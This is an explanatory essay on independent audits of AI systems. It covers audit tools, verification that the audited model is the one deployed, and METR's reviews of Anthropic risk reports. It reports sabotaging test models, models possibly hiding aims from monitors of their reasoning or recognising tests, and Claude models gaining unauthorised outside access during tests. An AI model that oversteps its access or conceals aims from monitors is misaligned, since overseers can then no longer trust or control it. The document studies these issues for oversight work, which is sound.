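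Petri's summary reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had usually flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but these got lost among thousands of others, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. The test was also fairly easy, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

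Extra material can make an automated investigator less successful. In AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigator access to Petri's transcripts, and its success rate fell from 35.5 to 30.9 per cent. It relied too heavily on what Petri had flagged and questioned the model less. It became much better at noticing that a model agreed with users who were wrong (41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but worse at noticing that a model withheld information to protect animals (37 of 64, down from 60). These rates are generous because the investigator succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

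*ANCHOR* (2026) presents an auditing agent that plays a malicious user and tests whether other agents will help with harms based on real cases. It argues that earlier auditing agents made the tested models look safer than they were, because they either refused to play such roles or failed to draw out harmful behaviour.

### Can an auditor use the auditee's tool?

There are good arguments for letting an independent auditor use Petri to examine an Anthropic model. Anyone can read and change Petri's code, and the auditor can choose the scenarios, the auditor model and the judge. According to Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research. Few audit firms could build an equally good tool, and using the same one for several providers makes the results easier to compare.

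Anthropic also handed control of Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, in May 2026 (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 2026). Anthropic said this would help keep Petri independent of any AI lab.

The handover doesn't remove every conflict of interest. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, so it will normally know how a model performs on the standard scenarios before an outside auditor runs them, and may already have fixed the faults they reveal. Those scenarios also influence what an auditor looks for. Sheshadri and colleagues found that Petri's original set covered a fairly narrow range, largely opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. That set would be a poor test of whether a model marks women down for career breaks, for example.

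The choice of judge is a more serious problem. If a Claude model grades the conversations, the audited company is supplying the judge of its own product, and the two models may share blind spots. Meridian's ownership of the code doesn't change this. Using judges from several companies, as Anthropic did for version 2.0, reduces the risk, though models from different companies can still make the same mistakes.

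Given these objections, running Petri with its standard settings shouldn't count as an independent audit, since it would largely repeat the provider's own assessment. The objections don't justify rejecting the software, though, because an auditor can keep a fixed copy of the code, write private scenarios, choose a judge model from another company, and test the whole setup on models with known faults. People should then read a sample of the transcripts, including some that the judge scored as harmless.

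## Checking that the audited system is the one in use

An auditor tests one version of a system, but the hotel chain scores applicants with whichever version is running when they apply. The two can differ because of substitution or drift. In substitution, the provider shows the auditor one system and gives customers another. For example, it might let the auditor test its best model but send the hotel chain's CVs to a smaller, cheaper one. In drift, the auditor sees the real system, but the provider changes it afterwards. If the audit ends in March and the provider retrains the model in May, the women who apply in June get their scores from an unaudited model.

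A provider can save money by substituting another model, as Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* Smaller models cost less to run, as do quantized ones, whose weights are rounded to fewer digits. A provider may also reroute requests when its servers are busy, without meaning to deceive anyone.

An honest provider can track drift with good records. Substitution is harder to rule out, because the check has to work even if the provider is lying. The table lists the main methods, starting with the one that relies most on the provider's honesty.

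| Method | What a successful check shows | What the auditor must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Written declaration | The provider has said which version it runs | The provider's word |
| Hash | Two files are identical | That the provider runs the file it hashed |
| Comparison of outputs | The live answers resemble the audited model's | That the provider did not recognise the test |
| Hardware attestation | A particular machine loaded particular software | The chip maker, and the security of the software |
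| Zero-knowledge proof | Particular weights produced a particular answer | The cryptography, and the link between those weights and the audit |

### Declarations, signatures and hashes

In a written declaration, the provider names the version it showed the auditor and promises to serve that version and report any changes. This costs almost nothing and works for a model of any size. It proves only that the provider made the promise, though a provider that breaks it may face legal action.

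Asking the model which version it is does not help. When Cai and colleagues asked several open models about themselves, the answers gave at most the model family and developer. Direct questions about a model's size or number format got a reliable answer less than 5 per cent of the time. An instruction such as "You are LLaMA" usually made another company's model identify itself as Meta's.

A provider can also attach a digital signature and version number to each answer. This gives the customer lasting evidence of what the provider claimed, which is useful if the claim later turns out not to match the company's internal logs. But Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that this receipt comes from the company the customer suspects of cheating. A stronger signature would tie an answer to specific weights in a way the provider could not fake. *AViD Workshop 2026* quotes a public commitment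 by Anthropic to develop a prototype.

Hashes (file fingerprints) make a declaration more precise. During the audit, the auditor computes hashes of the weights, the standing instructions, the filters and the routing rules. Anyone who later gets access to the provider's files can compute the hashes again and see whether anything has changed. Hashing takes little longer than reading the files, so it is practical even for the largest models.

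A matching hash doesn't show that the provider is using the audited weights. The provider could keep them on a disk and serve another model. Similarly, the reviewers of Huawei's code could not be sure that British networks ran the code they had read. Customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so they can't compute a hash themselves.

### Comparing live answers with the audited model

To check from outside whether the provider has substituted a different model, an auditor can compare the live service's answers with those of the audited model. The answers will rarely be identical, even if the provider is honest. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to commercial services with random sampling switched off and ran the same models on their own machines. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

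The comparison therefore has to be statistical, and simple tests are weak. Text classifiers that could tell unrelated models apart about 98 per cent of the time did no better than guessing at distinguishing a model from its quantized version. A more sophisticated test, which compares the overall distribution of answers, became useless when only 20 per cent of the answers came from the quantized version.

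*API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a better test. The auditor sends 200 prompts, then runs the claimed model on a separate machine to measure how surprising it finds each answer. Each answer gets a score:

*z* = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

An honest provider's settings can raise or lower all the scores together, so the auditor first adjusts for this by choosing the level of randomness that centres them on zero. An answer from a different model tends to remain surprising after the adjustment. The auditor counts the answers with *z* above 3 and compares the count with the number that an honest provider's settings could produce.

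The researchers tested this on services that offered Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it, which have about 27 and 31 billion weights. When they replaced 10 per cent of the answers with another model's, the test detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent on each of 26 apparently honest services. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor (GPU).

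The test failed badly in one of the 16 settings. With ordinary user settings, it almost never detected answers from the previous Qwen release on the developer's own platform, and caught them only 7 per cent of the time when those answers made up a quarter of all answers. A provider that wants to cheat can choose the substitute that is hardest to detect.

The auditor also needs the claimed model's weights to calculate the scores. For a closed model like the one in our hiring example, the provider would have to allow the calculation on its own machines. Otherwise, the auditor could save a large set of answers during the audit and compare later answers with them. Either way, the comparison fails if the provider recognises the test prompts.

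### Attestation by secure hardware

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer in which the chip encrypts everything in memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip can also sign a statement of which software it has loaded, called an attestation report. In Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), *Double Blind Evals*, the process works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer burns a secret into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone recognise the chip's signature.
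2. As the enclave starts, it computes a hash of each layer of software before running it.
3. The chip signs the hashes together with a random number that the auditor has just chosen, so the provider can't reuse an old report.
4. The auditor compares the hashes with those of software that they, or someone they trust, have built from the public source code.
5. If everything matches, the auditor sends data to the enclave over an encrypted connection.

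To rule out substitution, the attestation report must also cover the weights and come from the machines that answer customers. If it came only from the machine used for the audit, the provider could still run something else for the hotel chain.

The auditor no longer has to take the provider's word but must trust the chip maker, which holds the signing keys and keeps its lowest layer of software secret. Trask and colleagues argue that an outside company renting out the machine could break the protection only by colluding with the chip maker. This assumes that the software has no security holes and that the keys never leak. Song adds that attackers may be able to infer secrets from a chip's physical behaviour, and that the method requires the provider to use certain GPUs.

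The protection slows the system only a little. When Cai and colleagues served Llama-3-8B from an Nvidia H100 GPU, the protection reduced the number of words produced per second by about 3 per cent with 64 simultaneous requests and by about 15 per cent with one.

### The double-blind pilots

Enclaves can also keep an auditor's private tests hidden from the provider. A double-blind evaluation hides the model's weights from the auditor and the test questions from the provider. The non-profit OpenMined has developed software for this, called PySyft. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute tried it in 2024 on a small public model, GPT-2, using five rows of a public biology dataset. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that neither side had secrets at risk in this trial.

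Google DeepMind announced the first test with real secrets on 27 August 2026, in Isaac, Messing and Lum's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unreleased prompts from the industry group MLCommons on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own prompts about harmful content in a local context.

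Google's weights and the evaluators' prompts went over encrypted connections into an enclave on Google Cloud. Each side can normally review the other's code before approving a run, but either may black out the secret parts of its own code. PySyft's companion software then checks that the hidden code uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. After both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to the agreed recipients.

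The pilot did not fully meet this design. Google's system used proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace, so the evaluators could not inspect all of the code or confirm that it stayed within the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. Google owned the model, rented out the machine and helped vouch for it, and enclaves are much less convincing when one company has all these roles. The announcement's claim that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" therefore still depends partly on trusting Google.

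The pilot was also small. It used one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 40 billion weights at two bytes each. Larger models would need many connected enclaves, which Trask and colleagues leave for future work. They don't report how many prompts the evaluators ran or how the model scored. They say that computing was no longer the main obstacle, and that legal agreements and code review took more effort.

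Even with these limits, the pilot gave the evaluators' questions more protection than a contract alone. It did much less to rule out substitution, because Google supplied the weights and the procedure has no step for comparing them with the weights used to serve Gemini's customers. Google could make this comparison possible by publishing a hash of the enclave's weights and serving customers from attested machines that report the same hash.

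### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows, without revealing secret inputs, that someone did a calculation correctly. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) explains how a provider could use one. The provider publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the weights without disclosing them, and sends a proof with each answer. The customer checks the proof against the commitment. If the auditor has confirmed that the commitment belongs to the audited weights, the customer knows that the audited model produced the answer, without having to trust the provider or a chip maker.

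These proofs became practical for large models only very recently. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for one run of a model with 7 billion weights. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* still called proofs for models with tens of billions of weights "computationally prohibitive".

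Anthropic's FlashProve has since proved answers from Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights and uses 16 billion of them for each token. Solberg (2026) describes FlashProve in *Sable*, a paper on a competing system. FlashProve hides the weights, and each proof is about 19 megabytes. According to Song, making a proof takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server takes to read the same text.

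FlashProve handled up to 1,024 tokens at a time, or about 750 English words, which is too few for many CVs plus a job description. By default, it checks only one token of the answer. That could cover the screening model's score, if the score is a single digit, but not the explanation the recruiter reads.

Solberg's own system, Sable, checks the whole answer, including any random choices the model made. For Qwen2.5-32B, a proof covering 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds on one GPU and cost 6.4 cents. At that rate, proofs for 10,000 applications would cost $640 and take one GPU almost 11 days. But each proof reveals a little about the calculation, so Sable is not zero-knowledge. About 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so the system suits models whose weights are already public.

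Both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary decimal arithmetic on GPUs gives slightly different results from one run to the next. Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely next token as the original in 86.3 per cent of cases. Because the two versions sometimes differ, the provider must serve the whole-number version to customers, and the auditor must test that version too.

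Song proposes leaving the live model unchanged and proving only a random sample of its calculations. Like a random sample of training documents, this sample catches widespread faults but can miss rare ones. At the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every answer and still pass. Lowering this limit on skipped computation to 10 per cent makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. Song's prototype needed 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

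A provider can also prove the result of an audit. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) describes a proof that a committed model achieved a given test score. Users can then challenge the provider to show that the same weights produced the answers they received. Auditors can also use ZkAudit, the method for answering their questions about hidden training data, to get answers about the weights, but it reveals the model's architecture, as *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) acknowledges. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) gives an image classifier and a recommendation model as examples of models that ZkAudit supports, and both are far simpler than a chat model.

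A proof covers only the calculation it describes. If a surname check drops a woman's application before it reaches the model, the model produces no answer, so there is no calculation to prove. The provider would have to prove what happened to every application, including the ones it rejected early.

### When an audit conclusion should expire

Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. For the screening model, the auditor could list the hashes of the weights, filters and instructions, along with the countries and jobs the test covered. If the hotel chain started recruiting in a new country, the finding might no longer apply, even if every hash still matched.

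Illinois, New York City and the EU's Digital Services Act all set a fixed interval of one year between audits. A fixed deadline is easy to enforce and requires a new check even if nobody has noticed a problem. But a provider could replace its model the day after an audit and keep the favourable report until the next audit. Brundage and colleagues would use periodic reviews mainly for things that change slowly, such as a company's management and safety culture.

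Some proposals call for an extra review after a new release or a serious incident. This matches effort to risk, but somebody has to tell the auditor about the event. A provider might describe a new model as a minor update, or not mention it. Automatic alerts when a hash changes would help, provided they come from the machines that serve customers.

Continuous monitoring is the best way to catch fast changes. An auditor could send a few applications through the hotel chain's account every day and watch for shifts in the scores. But frequent testing also produces more false alarms. If an auditor ran a monthly test with a 6.9 per cent false-alarm rate, an honest provider would have about a 58 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, assuming the tests were independent. The auditor should therefore repeat a test that raises an alarm before withdrawing the conclusion.

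### How large a change needs a new audit?

There is no agreed rule for when a change to an audited system requires a new audit. Requiring one whenever a hash changes would be too strict, since correcting a spelling mistake in the standing instructions changes the hash. The amount of new training is also a poor guide, because training on only a few hundred poisoned documents can plant a backdoor.

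Even rounding the weights can have uneven effects. Cai and colleagues found that quantizing Llama-3-8B lowered its score on a general-knowledge test only from 62.8 to 62.3 per cent, but lowered its score on a mathematics test from 20.4 to 15.2 per cent. Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen3-32B scored 1.7 points lower than the original on school mathematics problems, but it began 527 of its 1,319 answers in a long-winded, step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the original. An auditor who checked only the overall score would have missed most of this change.

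Auditors would do better to measure how far an update changes the result they reported. Suppose the audited model selected 300 of 1,000 men and 270 of 1,000 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's was 0.90. After each update, the auditor runs the same 2,000 applications again. If 30 or fewer decisions change, the ratio in this sample cannot fall below the four-fifths threshold of 0.80. If 31 women are no longer selected and nothing else changes, it falls to 0.797.

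A model that only just passed would have much less room for change. With an original ratio of 0.81, it would fail if the update selected four fewer women. The auditor would also need to replace some of the applications each time, in case the provider had tuned the update to the old ones.

This method works for a measurable criterion such as a selection rate, but it reveals little about faults that the original test did not cover. A completely new model should therefore get a new audit even if it makes the same 2,000 decisions, because the auditor's findings about the old training data and code may no longer apply. For smaller updates, the auditor should state in the original report how much can change before a new audit is needed, because a provider that has already built the next version has a strong incentive to call the change minor.

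## What an auditor may conclude, and how firmly

The evidence will still have gaps after the auditor of the screening model has read the code, sampled the data, run the tests and confirmed which version the hotel chain uses. The auditor should therefore word the conclusion so that readers know how far they can rely on it. Financial auditors have standard terms for this, and AI auditors have begun to borrow them.

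### Limited and reasonable assurance

In a full audit of a company's accounts, the auditor aims for reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute. The auditor tests the company's controls, checks a sample of transactions against outside evidence such as bank confirmations, and makes a positive statement that, in the auditor's opinion, the accounts give a fair picture.

A review of a company's accounts costs less than an audit and gives only limited assurance. The accountant mainly questions managers and looks for figures that seem out of line, then reports only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the accounts are wrong. A manager who lies consistently has a good chance of going undetected.

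To give limited assurance about the screening model, an auditor might read the provider's own bias tests, question the engineers, and report finding no sign of a breach of the four-fifths rule. To give reasonable assurance, the auditor would test a representative sample of applications and check the code and settings before stating that the model meets the rule.

### The four opinions

Financial auditors choose among four opinions, depending on what they found and how much they could examine. A fault is "material" if it is large enough to matter to readers, and "pervasive" if it extends well beyond one part of the accounts.

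| Opinion | When the auditor gives it | Example for the screening model |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable (unqualified) | There is enough evidence and no material fault | The model meets the four-fifths rule for every job |
| Favourable with reservations (qualified) | A material fault or gap in the evidence affects only one part | The model meets the rule for every job except kitchen work |
| Unfavourable (adverse) | There is enough evidence, and the faults are material and pervasive | The model breaks the rule for most jobs |
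| Withheld (disclaimer) | So much evidence is missing that material, pervasive faults could exist | The provider has no record of which applications reached the model |

An auditor needs evidence of a fault to give an unfavourable opinion, but withholds an opinion when they don't know whether a fault exists. The Digital Services Act lists only three opinions: positive, positive with comments, and negative. Auditors have still withheld opinions under the Act.

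### Materiality

An error in a company's accounts is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of people who rely on them. Financial auditors usually set a threshold in advance, often around 5 per cent of pre-tax profit. If the profit is £10 million, errors that add up to less than £500,000 would not normally change the auditor's opinion. Auditors also consider the nature of an error, because a small one can be material if it hides a bribe or makes a loss look like a profit.

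This is harder for AI, partly because the faults have no common unit. Suppose the screening model scores women slightly lower, occasionally reveals another applicant's address, and ranks people by religion if the recruiter words the request cleverly. The auditor can't add these faults together and compare the total with a limit.

The people who rely on an AI audit also have very different interests. A hotel chain might accept a model that wrongly rejects 30 of 10,000 applicants. But if those 30 are the only applicants who have worked for a mosque, the fault is material to them, and probably to a court.

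It is harder still to judge whether a rare fault is material. A model that gives usable instructions for a weapon once in a million conversations might do more harm than one that makes small mistakes every day. The auditor must estimate how likely the rare fault is and how much harm it could do, and for new dangers there are few past cases to go on. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature for the risk of losing control of AI, because companies don't make standardised claims about this risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way of measuring it.

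An auditor can judge each fault by how much it affects a specific claim. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) grades its objections this way. An issue is minor if it is very unlikely to change the company's main conclusion, significant if it adds real uncertainty but does not overturn it, and critical if it is likely to affect it.

The method works well for precise claims. If the provider claims a selection ratio of at least 0.80, a bug that lowers the ratio from 0.90 to 0.88 is not material to that claim, while one that lowers it from 0.81 to 0.79 is. Nobody can say which bugs matter if the provider claims only that its model is "fair". A leak of applicants' addresses would not affect the ratio, so the auditor also has to ask whether the provider has left out an important claim.

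### The four AI Assurance Levels

Financial auditing has two common levels of assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four for frontier AI, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor examines more of the company and relies less on what the company says.

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Typically a few weeks | Months | Several years | Continuous |
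| Access | Queries to several versions, output probabilities, a few internal documents | Grey-box access, sample logs, some training data, safety documents, staff | White-box access to all models, the training data, any decision or process | Full access, tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice |
| Methods | Private tests, brief red-teaming, interviews about who is responsible for what | Repeating some company tests, longer red-teaming, comparing policy with practice | Automated monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen | Hardware checks, several unconnected audit teams, rewards for whistleblowers |
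| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in policy | Sloppy practice, cherry-picked results, basic security failures | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, even with fairly small hidden training runs |
| Can miss | Abilities that take skill to draw out, any intentional concealment | Faults in areas the auditor did not sample, sophisticated fraud | Tampering with the monitoring, compromised hardware | Completely new ways of evading checks |
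| Estimated cost | $300,000–$600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Forecast readiness (January 2026) | Already feasible | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues are very uncertain about the costs, and their dates for the top two levels depend on large investments beginning soon. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They concede AAL-1 would not count as an audit under some other professions' standards. They intend AAL-4 for cases such as a safety agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

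The levels are a better guide to favourable conclusions than to unfavourable ones. In a few weeks, using only queries, an auditor could establish that the screening model selects women at 0.7 times the rate of men, and years of white-box access would not overturn that result. From the same queries, the auditor could conclude very little about whether the model contains a backdoor. Stating a level for each conclusion would therefore be more accurate than giving the whole audit a single grade.

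The forecast for AAL-2 has turned out roughly right. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, assessed the risk from AI agents used inside the companies, but its assessment window was only a month. METR staff later spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on computing, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). This second assessment came a few months after the forecast date and was close to AAL-2 in length and depth, but it addressed one question about the pace of research instead of the company's safety practices in general.

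AAL-3 looks unlikely by early 2027. Anthropic announced in October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". METR also took no fee for its autumn assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Both are steps towards AAL-3, which requires funding from someone other than the auditee. But AAL-3 also requires years of monitoring, and an arrangement that began in 2026 cannot have provided that by early 2027. AAL-4 is further away, since the double-blind trial at Google DeepMind involved only one small model on one GPU.

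### Audits that end in pass or fail

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) proposes a simpler form of conclusion, in which a system passes only if it meets every condition on a public list. In this "criterion audit", an independent auditor draws up the list from a law or standard, making each condition clear enough to leave no doubt about whether the system meets it. Several of the researchers work for BABL AI, an audit firm that has used the method under New York City's hiring law.

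A pass or fail is easy to act on. The hotel chain can write it into a contract, and the provider can't present a list of serious faults as a broadly positive report. The provider also bears the burden of proof, because any condition it can't show it has met counts against it.

A pass does not show how narrowly the model passed or how good the evidence was. A model with a selection ratio of 0.81 in a small sample gets the same result as one with 0.99 in a large sample. Clear conditions also tend to concern procedure. An auditor can easily verify that a provider calculated selection rates for men and women, but a model with a ratio of 0.7 could meet that condition.

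Lam and colleagues let auditors either test the system directly or check evidence from the provider's tests. They build their procedure around the second approach, partly because auditors may lack the distance to judge their own tests impartially. This concern is reasonable, but having another team repeat some of the tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, would address it better. An auditor who only reads the provider's evidence is also more likely to be misled by what the provider has left out.

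### Errors of scope

A conclusion can be correct about what the auditor examined and still mislead readers about what they care about. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this happens.

Auditors who examine one product can wrongly draw a conclusion about the whole company. The provider of the screening model may also have a version fine-tuned for a bank, a cheaper version for small firms and an unfinished model used only by staff. Evidence that the hotel chain's version treats women fairly is not evidence about the others. The unreleased models may be the most important ones to examine. For this reason, METR (2025) planned its risk assessments around each company as a whole instead of one model at a time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers an unreleased "Model 2" as well as Claude Mythos 5.

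A finding can also depend on a setting that has changed or never worked as the auditor assumed. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous content. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company then raised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Anyone who had relied on the earlier rating had also relied on the faulty classifiers.

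Parts of a system that are safe separately may be unsafe together. Suppose the screening model gives men and women the same average score of 60, and the hotel chain's software correctly forwards every applicant who scores at least 76. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 for men and 8 for women, about 9.1 per cent of men and 2.3 per cent of women reach the cut-off, so women are forwarded at about a quarter of the rate of men. An auditor who checked only the averages and another who checked only the cut-off software would both have found nothing wrong.

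A company may protect its public service well and its internal systems badly. An auditor might find that customers can't get past the screening model's filters, but that a thief could copy the main model's weights from a training machine and run it without filters.

### Testing "we found no evidence of"

Auditors often write that they "found no evidence of" a fault, which can make a weak search sound reassuring if they don't state how long they searched and what access they had. Brundage and colleagues use this wording about help with cyberattacks in one of their sample conclusions for AAL-1, but they also state that the auditor had three weeks and access only through queries.

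The value of a clean result depends on how likely the auditor was to find the fault if it existed. Let *p* be the probability of a fault before the audit, and *d* the probability that the audit would detect it. If the audit finds nothing, and false alarms are not a concern, the probability of a fault falls to

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that one of the provider's models breaks the four-fifths rule. If the auditor finds no breach using a test that would detect 90 per cent of breaches, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. If the test would detect only 30 per cent, the chance falls to about 15 per cent. If the breach would be in the bank's version and the auditor tested only the hotel chain's, the test could not detect it and the chance remains 20 per cent. In all three cases, the auditor could truthfully write, "We found no evidence that the provider's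 models disadvantage women."

A better conclusion would include the version tested, the dates, the number of applications, the smallest gap the test could reliably detect, and the versions the auditor did not test.

A search for security incidents can miss some because its scope is too narrow. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while collecting material for METR, and they contained a fourth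 incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding the known cases again is a useful but fairly weak check, because all four came from tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic could measure *d* more convincingly by planting 50 varied incidents in the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

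### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR has reviewed several of these reports, mostly assessing the company's argument and evidence instead of examining the whole company.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe. The argument rested on three claims about Claude Opus 4: it was unreliable at very complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and it was unlikely to have stable, dangerous goals. METR read the unredacted report, an internal review of it and samples of test data. It agreed with the first claim and mostly agreed with the other two.

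METR's main objection was that a model might learn to hide bad aims without mentioning them in its written reasoning, so monitoring that reasoning would not expose them. The model might also recognise tests without writing that it had. METR recorded no critical issues, three significant ones and nine minor ones, and it accepted the overall conclusion, partly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited. It called the risk of sabotage "low" in the summary and, for use inside Anthropic, "very low" in the detailed assessment. Without an agreed scale, readers can't tell whether the difference is meaningful.

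METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, which matters because such pressure can teach a model to make its reasoning look harmless. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR wanted to compare the checklist with the accounts of employees who had not seen the company's answers, but managed to interview only one, so much of the evidence still depended on Anthropic's own statements.

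In March 2026, METR finished its next review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it considered several supporting claims weak. It thought the model's ability to recognise tests might have distorted Anthropic's assessment, which had also missed some mild misbehaviour. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

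The incident that Anthropic discovered in August weakens this last reason a little. An early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a real system in January, and nobody had noticed by the time METR wrote its review. This happened in a test, not in public use, so it does not refute METR's statement, but it shows that incidents may have occurred even when none are known.

METR's most critical review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), examined Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR judged that the evidence did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a negative. It also overlooked the possibility that AI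 could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It still accepted the conclusion because its own tests suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. METR was right to judge the argument and the conclusion separately, since a poor argument can have a true conclusion. But Anthropic's report deserves little credit for the conclusion.

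METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had by then raised its own rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

For the section on automated research, METR had the same, much deeper access as in its autumn assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public report stated that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*,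 writes that the private version expressed less certainty, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. The difference from 2 is immaterial, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

METR accepted the main conclusion about catastrophic risk in October 2025 and in March, May and November 2026, despite objecting to Anthropic's evidence. In the first three reviews, it relied partly on the model's limits or the lack of known harm. Both reasons will be weaker for more capable models, so evidence of the same quality should not be enough for METR to agree in future.

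### When the provider refuses access

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an "adverse inference" when a company refuses access without adequate justification, treating the refusal as evidence against the company. They cite two financial auditing standards, the international ISA 705 and the PCAOB's AS 3105, but both require a more cautious response. If a client withholds evidence and the auditor can't get it another way, the auditor normally gives a qualified opinion or declines to give one, and under ISA 705 may have to resign. The auditor needs evidence that the accounts are wrong to give an adverse opinion.

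A refusal is evidence of a fault only if providers with a fault are more likely to refuse than those without one. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the provider's training records contain something damaging. If 60 per cent of providers with damaging records would refuse to hand over copies, and 30 per cent of the others would too, a refusal raises the chance to 33 per cent. The auditor then offers to read the records on the provider's premises without copying anything. If 50 per cent of providers with damaging records would refuse this safer offer, but only 5 per cent of the others, refusing it would by itself raise the chance from 20 to 71 per cent.

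An auditor who is denied access should ask why, propose a safer form of access, and look for other evidence before drawing any conclusion. Brundage and colleagues also want an independent body to settle disputes about access.

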